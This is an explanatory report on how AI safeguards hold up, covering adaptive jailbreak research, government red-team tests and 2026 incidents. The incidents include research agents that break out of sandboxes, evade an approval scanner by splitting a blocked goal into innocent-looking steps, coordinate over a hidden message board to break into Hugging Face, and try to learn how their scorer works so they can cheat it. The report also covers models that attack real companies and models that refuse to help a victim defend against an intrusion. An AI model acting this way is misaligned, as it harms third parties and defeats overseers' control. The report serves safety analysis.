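Fixed attacks can make a weak defence look almost perfect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which software or people adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

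Two of the defences, for example, change the text a model receives so that the model keeps to the user's task and ignores instructions hidden in other material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded against both defences more than 95 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Participants broke every defence in the contest scenarios, where the fixed attacks all failed.

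A third defence adds an instruction to the model's prompt. Its inventors optimised the wording by testing it against known attacks, but one adaptive method got past it 98 percent of the time and another 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with such instructions and the kinds that worked without them. Optimising the instructions had apparently blocked particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

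No certificate like those for image classifiers covers every wording of a harmful request, so a chatbot's developer has to rely on testers who try hard to get past its safeguards.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full access to the model's internals. They also attacked each defence on its own, whereas a commercial product may have several. Their 90 percent figure therefore shows that these defences have a limit, but not what it costs to reach it. FAR.AI does give prices, but only for fixed attacks.

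### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to measuring how much effort an adaptive attack on a finished product takes. Its experts attack leading developers' systems, with the developers' cooperation, and record how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get the second to do so. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

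The two figures measure somewhat different work. In the first test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the second the expert had to develop a new attack. Someone had presumably spent time discovering the public weakness too. Developing a universal jailbreak takes far more effort than using a copy, so seven hours of protection can shrink to minutes if the finder publishes the attack. The developer of a hosted model can then block it, and the amount of harm depends partly on how quickly the developer does so.

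The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some other recent systems, so the 40-fold gain applies to the best-protected products in their best-protected domain.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers put the most effort into biology, and some of their classifiers screen only for it. Biological weapons may also be easier to screen for, because blocking requests with few legitimate uses annoys few honest users. Computer security engineers, by contrast, ask many of the same questions as criminals.

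The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. One of those layers is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic tested an early version through thousands of hours of red-teaming and introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described a more efficient successor in 2026. OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards in their tests came from more than a year of this kind of testing and repair.

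A more capable model does not automatically resist attacks better. Using results from a public contest, the institute found that scores on a science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. It concludes that developers' effort matters most. A developer could also weaken its safeguards by improving only the main model, if the new model understands a language or code that an older monitor can't read.

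Expert hours may stop being a useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the expert's work, an attacker can replace scarce skill with computing power, which anyone can buy. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of computer security has long relied on the shortage of skilled people, and that AI agents will remove this protection.

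### Four chatbots and an ordinary subscription

Attackers with much less skill can also succeed if they are persistent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two tests concerned a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two concerned damage to the electrical grid.

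In every test, GAO's prompts triggered refusals, content removal or account suspensions, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. GAO judged the plans feasible after checking them through research, surveillance and expert interviews. The chatbots had put together existing information in hours rather than weeks or months.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full GAO report, the investigators used ordinary user accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then wrote follow-up messages in response to each chatbot's answers, and these worked. Nasr and colleagues found the same difference using far more computing power. Tests over several messages have often, though not always, had higher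 success rates than single prompts.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. A test that scored each answer separately would therefore have given ChatGPT about 99 percent. An ordinary user could learn a lot from that score about how ChatGPT usually behaves, but an attacker can discard the refusals and keep the rest. A harmful plan may also be spread over several answers that each look acceptable on their own.

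FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while GAO got what it wanted from both Claude and ChatGPT. These results are compatible because GAO used earlier versions, asked about different things, and let its investigators adapt. GAO also needed only one usable plan, while FAR.AI counted an attack only if it succeeded on three quarters of a domain's requests. A model with no universal jailbreak may still fail against a patient subscriber who wants one particular thing.

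GAO ran only one test on each chatbot and did not publish which result belonged to which company, so readers can't use its findings to rank the chatbots. Professional investigators may also be more persistent than the novices they were pretending to be. GAO did not build or use anything, so it judged the plans feasible using only the checks it could safely make.

### Small chances, repeated

More recent tests suggest that a single attack on a leading model rarely succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests in breaking AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column below uses the biological figure to show how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent.

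| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts, while one who keeps repeating a bad idea might never succeed. A developer can also ban an account after several suspicious requests, which makes repeated attempts harder in practice than in a test.

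In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts succeed independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-6.1 Terra and about 6 against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The averages also hide large differences between attackers. Gray Swan reports that a group of 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 ever broke a model, but those who did averaged 133 successful attempts each. A developer who tested a safeguard with a few randomly chosen people could easily miss everyone able to break it.

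Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, started a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The index currently covers only common attack techniques, so a high score is mainly evidence of protection against attackers with modest skill.

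Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself, without separate classifiers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and leave the classifiers out, so testing without them more fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face.

### Models that attackers can retrain

An attacker with an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing, without having to find the right prompt. Their main expense is the computing needed for fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

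Researchers have tried two main ways to increase the skill and resources an attack requires. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safe behaviour hard to train away. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker must then obtain suitable data and teach it to the model, which takes more computing power and probably more expertise than recovering knowledge the model already has.

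Neither method had solved the problem by late 2025. The institute reported less progress in protecting open-weight systems than closed ones, even in exploratory academic work. It had seen early evidence that filtering could keep a model from learning harmful abilities while leaving useful ones intact, but did not know how precise or effective filtering would be in practice.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test of filtering in open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. Filtering worked and mainly affected the abilities it was meant to remove, but it did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. It may therefore stop someone who uses the model as downloaded but may fail against someone with the data and computing power to retrain it.

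Zhuo and colleagues give another reason to expect limits. Many cyberattacks depend on general reasoning about software, which no developer would want to remove, and an agent with internet access can look up facts missing from its training. The argument is most convincing for computer security, where a model can work out a new attack by examining a program. It seems weaker for biology, where a result may depend on laboratory details that are hard to find or deduce. Zhuo and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, so this difference between the fields still needs to be tested.

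### When another model can do the same

The protection a safeguard gives also depends on what else an attacker can use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so safety depends heavily on the least protected models within reach. If a $102 attack on Grok 4.5 gives an attacker everything they need, safeguards that cost $14,200 to break on another model add no protection, but they still help if that model can do something Grok 4.5 can't. FAR.AI's results don't show which is the case, because Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker.

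According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned anyone who was not a US citizen from using it or Claude Mythos, a version Anthropic offered to trusted organisations without the safeguards. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

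Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did. If that was right, the ban did little to stop this misuse, because an attacker could use another model. But the same jailbreak could still be harmful in a more capable model, where it might give someone access to abilities that other models lacked. To resolve the dispute, testers would have to give the jailbroken model and its competitors the same tasks and compare the results.

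The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the model with the new protection. A narrow jailbreak like the one Anthropic described might not have counted in FAR.AI's test anyway, since it might not have worked on the required three quarters of cyber requests.

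Anthropic also asked for an industry-wide way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed one, modelled on the scores security experts give software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework would grade a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. If Anthropic's description was accurate, the Fable 5 jailbreak would have scored low on capability and scope. A jailbreak's capability grade could also fall over time, as other models learn to do the same things.

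Even a strong safeguard on a leading model has a limited useful life. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". The UK AI Security Institute describes it as the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious people can practically use it. Defenders can use this time to fix software, strengthen rules or use the same capability for protection. The institute argues that safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can extend the buffer even if they can't prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a system with a given ability has historically fallen fast.

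The buffer seems to be getting shorter for cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, an attacker can use it to avoid the closed model's safeguards. The buffer can end sooner if another company releases an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards.

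## Incidents in AI systems in use

Researchers testing a safeguard choose which conditions to change, but in real use several can change at once unplanned, and the first sign of a problem may be the harm itself. The five episodes below involve a chatbot, research models at two AI companies and a fleet of driverless taxis. Some of the episodes began as tests, but the models ended up acting on public websites or other companies' computers.

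### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

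OpenAI published the statement on 26 August, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the messages could be true, since a safeguard can work many times in a conversation and fail later.

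The safeguard relied on conversations being short. OpenAI said it had learned of the weakness over time but gave no date, so we can't tell how long it went unnoticed. In September 2025 the company introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In October it reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations in its own test.

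### A model that kept trying

AI agents can also run for much longer than the designers of their safeguards expected. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a research model because of its failures. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

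In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up on that step, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its result publicly.

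The sandbox had relied partly on models giving up. Its good record was weak evidence of its strength, because no earlier model had tried so persistently to get out. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nothing bad came of this, but if the post had contained a dangerous secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back. OpenAI does not say how long the breach went unnoticed.

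The model also got past approval checks, which blocked forbidden actions and asked the user about sensitive ones. The checks evaluated each action separately, so they could catch harm only if it was visible in a single step. In one case, a scanner blocked the model as it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. It openly explained in its reasoning and its comments to the user that the steps were meant to do this, so someone reading the whole session could easily have seen the problem.

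OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that tracks whole sessions. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long sessions. It had described a similar weakness in ChatGPT a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws.

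According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that protect the company's products. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it relied on the sandbox to contain them. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal package store that did have internet access. This was safe only if the agents could not use the store to get onto the internet themselves.

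Staff also expected the agents to work separately. But in May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving messages for each other in the store, and by 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI then had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
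| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The store had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it, blocked the known route and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
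| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models on 20 July |

By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. They first broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI made the connection nine days later, almost eight weeks after the first unintended internet access in May. Staff had noticed parts of the problem throughout that time. Those who responded on 27 June had identified the message board but treated what they saw as part of a test. By the time the intrusion ended, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

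The agents had failed at many of their assigned tasks, and this seems to have driven much of their behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents allowed more reasoning also took part more often, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than its products do.

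Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the evaluation group METR. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

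OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the attack on Hugging Face unethical and left. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". Refusals by some agents were not enough to protect Hugging Face because so many agents were sharing what they found.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that the testing set-up mattered a great deal. A hundredfold reduction in the number of agents on the message board would still have left about a dozen, and one agent can be enough if it finds a way out and tells the rest.

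OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim may be too favourable because, while investigating the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to find such behaviour.

Outlook Business reported that leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Refusing to handle attack material is a reasonable precaution if most people who bring it intend harm, but during an intrusion the victim has the same material and needs help quickly.

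After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure. It separately paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

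OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests for models that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The internet connection was open from the start, so the models had not broken out of the test environments. It was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied those environments.

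Each model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in breaking into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each was told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems it could attack. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure the models' full ability, so safety depended on the models being isolated from the internet, which they were not. The false claim that everything was a simulation added to the danger because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

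Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The earliest dated from April, so the lapse had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed either.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, for which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed what the models saw.

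| Model | During the incident | In the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was a real company and kept attacking | Attacked significantly less often when given signs that it had no permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Acted much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real |
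| An internal research model | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Kept attacking in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but the September analysis found this too generous. When researchers showed Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the session, it judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system, whereas it had clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its steps during the incident.

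A plain statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder about which systems were in scope also helped, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had taken one step since, and in 40 percent when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a single warning at the start of such a task might not protect for long.

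Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misbehaviour this serious. None had combined an exercise that could not be solved within its limits with conflicting signs of whether the environment was real or simulated. When researchers later built such a test, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. All three models first stated that the environment was simulated, which was true in the new test, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

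Anthropic found that the classifiers protecting its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

Correct information about the connection might not have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

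### Too many cars asking at once

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a safeguard that worked well for a single car but not for hundreds. Its cars are built to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go ahead and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

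On 20 December 2025 a power cut left almost a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent confirmation requests faster than remote staff could handle them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the traffic jams.

The check depended on staff being able to keep up with requests. Suppose they can answer 100 requests an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, cars seldom wait long. If 150 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour, so after two hours a new request has 100 ahead of it and waits an hour. On an ordinary day, cars send requests at different times and from different places. A power cut causes many cars to send them at once, so the number of requests can jump from well below what staff can handle to well above it.

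One self-driving car can safely stop on a quiet street to request guidance, but many cars doing so at once become a hazard. Similarly, the isolation valves at Fukushima were a precaution that did harm in conditions their designers had not planned for.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that some signals were dark from noon but requests did not far exceed normal levels until about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., so by its account the overload had lasted nearly an hour. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not continue without outside help. Over 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

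*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before Waymo's remote staff became overloaded. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending it did not immediately clear its vehicles from the streets.

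Waymo also had a telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on this line. The line was a poor backup for the remote checks because the same surge slowed both.

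Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. There had been warnings. In June 2025, city dispatchers had needed five calls and 38 minutes on the same line, and Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith recalls that he and a colleague had earlier called for emergency plans that allow for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

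Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they don't need to ask for confirmation at dark signals, according to a company director in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same overload, but it removes a human check when the streets are most confusing. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage, though Waymo's account does not separate the crossings a person confirmed from those the cars made alone.

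### What tests had missed

Most tests of safeguards measure whether a device or a model does its job. The incidents also show how people respond afterwards. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm and responders investigated it. A test of the software alone would have counted this as a success, but the responders misinterpreted the alarm. They had an innocent explanation available, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

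Incidents also show failures that occur only when many copies of a system run together. A single Waymo car at a dark traffic signal would not have overloaded anyone, and a single agent in a sandbox has no other agents to exchange messages with. To find such failures in advance, a developer has to test hundreds or thousands of copies at once, under a condition that affects them all.

Real use can also expose behaviour too rare for most tests to catch. Anthropic's six runs amounted to about one in every 23,500 it first reviewed. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one. This rate does not apply to Claude models in general, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise and all six depended on the faulty connection.

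Causes are much harder to separate in an incident than in an experiment. OpenAI's agents had hard tasks, long allowances for reasoning, few safeguards and a way to communicate, and its report attributes the outcome to a rare combination of such conditions. The incident alone can't show which of these conditions was essential. Anthropic similarly warned against treating its three models as a controlled comparison. The reruns supported this warning, because they made the apparent progress from Opus 4.7 to the research model that stopped look much less certain.

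### How incidents reach the public

An incident is recorded only if someone notices and reports it. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face had already announced one. Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant records. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

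A company that searches hard for incidents may look less safe than one that has never looked. We therefore can't rank developers by how many incidents they report, and a developer that reports none may have poor records.

Companies also control much of what outsiders learn, especially at first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions in the days after the disclosure while the company investigated. The full technical report came five weeks after the disclosure. METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on this one. Wijk and colleagues then spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents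 during training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They say OpenAI was very forthcoming and that they stand by their conclusions, but also that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when making some editing decisions.

Early accounts can be wrong even when a company is trying to be open. Anthropic published its first report within a week of starting its search, and later said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. Journalists can add further errors. Editors had to correct Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not escaped from their test environment. This error affects the choice of remedy, because making the environment harder to escape would not help if someone had left it with access to outside systems.

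At a hearing on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo at first withheld its data on stops, claiming it was confidential, then released the totals three weeks later. San Francisco still could not see where the stops happened or how long each one lasted.

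The city's own count is incomplete for a different reason. Its staff were answering about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual and put that work ahead of recording problems with driverless cars. Transit controllers reported more blocked vehicles verbally than were recorded in writing. Records of safeguard failures during emergencies may be incomplete because the people best placed to see them have little time to write them down.

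## What developers' safety rules assume

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of rules for handling the most severe risks from their models. The rules cover when a model needs stronger protection and which attackers that protection should stop, so they show the conditions in which the developers expect their safeguards to work.

The latest versions of the developers' safety rules are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April; and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. By August, it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*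 (Constantin, 2026).

### From a test result to a stronger safeguard

All three developers rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm in an area such as cyberattacks, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

Testers measure how close a model is to the threshold, using the kind of harness and computing power that people would probably use with it. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and usually add safeguards. These include security against theft of the model's weights (its parameters) and measures that apply during use, such as monitoring. But if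 staff judge that the model is still far from the real threshold, they may move the alert threshold instead.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". It won't release a model that reaches "High" until sufficient safeguards are in place. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The gap between the alert and the real threshold is a safety margin. Suppose a developer tests a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and sets the alert at a sixth of the level where it expects danger. A model just below the alert at one test will still be just under two thirds of that level at the next. The margin is reliable only if the developer can predict how the model's abilities grow with compute.

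Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a sixfold buffer of this kind. A year later the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict confidently. Anthropic (2026), the company's record of changes to the policy, shows that it considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale. The company replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. Google DeepMind still has a "safety buffer" but gives no figure. OpenAI allows for error by sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

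### The Astra finding

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

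OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Some of that work had therefore been done under weaker controls than OpenAI now thought necessary. If Astra already had these abilities in early August, OpenAI got no advance warning from the tests.

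Over the next few weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

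The response to Astra overlapped with the response to the July Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra had no part. Training paused for two weeks after the intrusion, but OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest one on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections as significantly strengthened. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions.

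In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers, stricter rules for risky accounts and investigations afterwards. In another test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. This is good evidence about Astra's aims only if Astra did not recognise the test, and in earlier experiments models often recognised tests.

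Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. OpenAI warned users that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

### When inability stops being an argument

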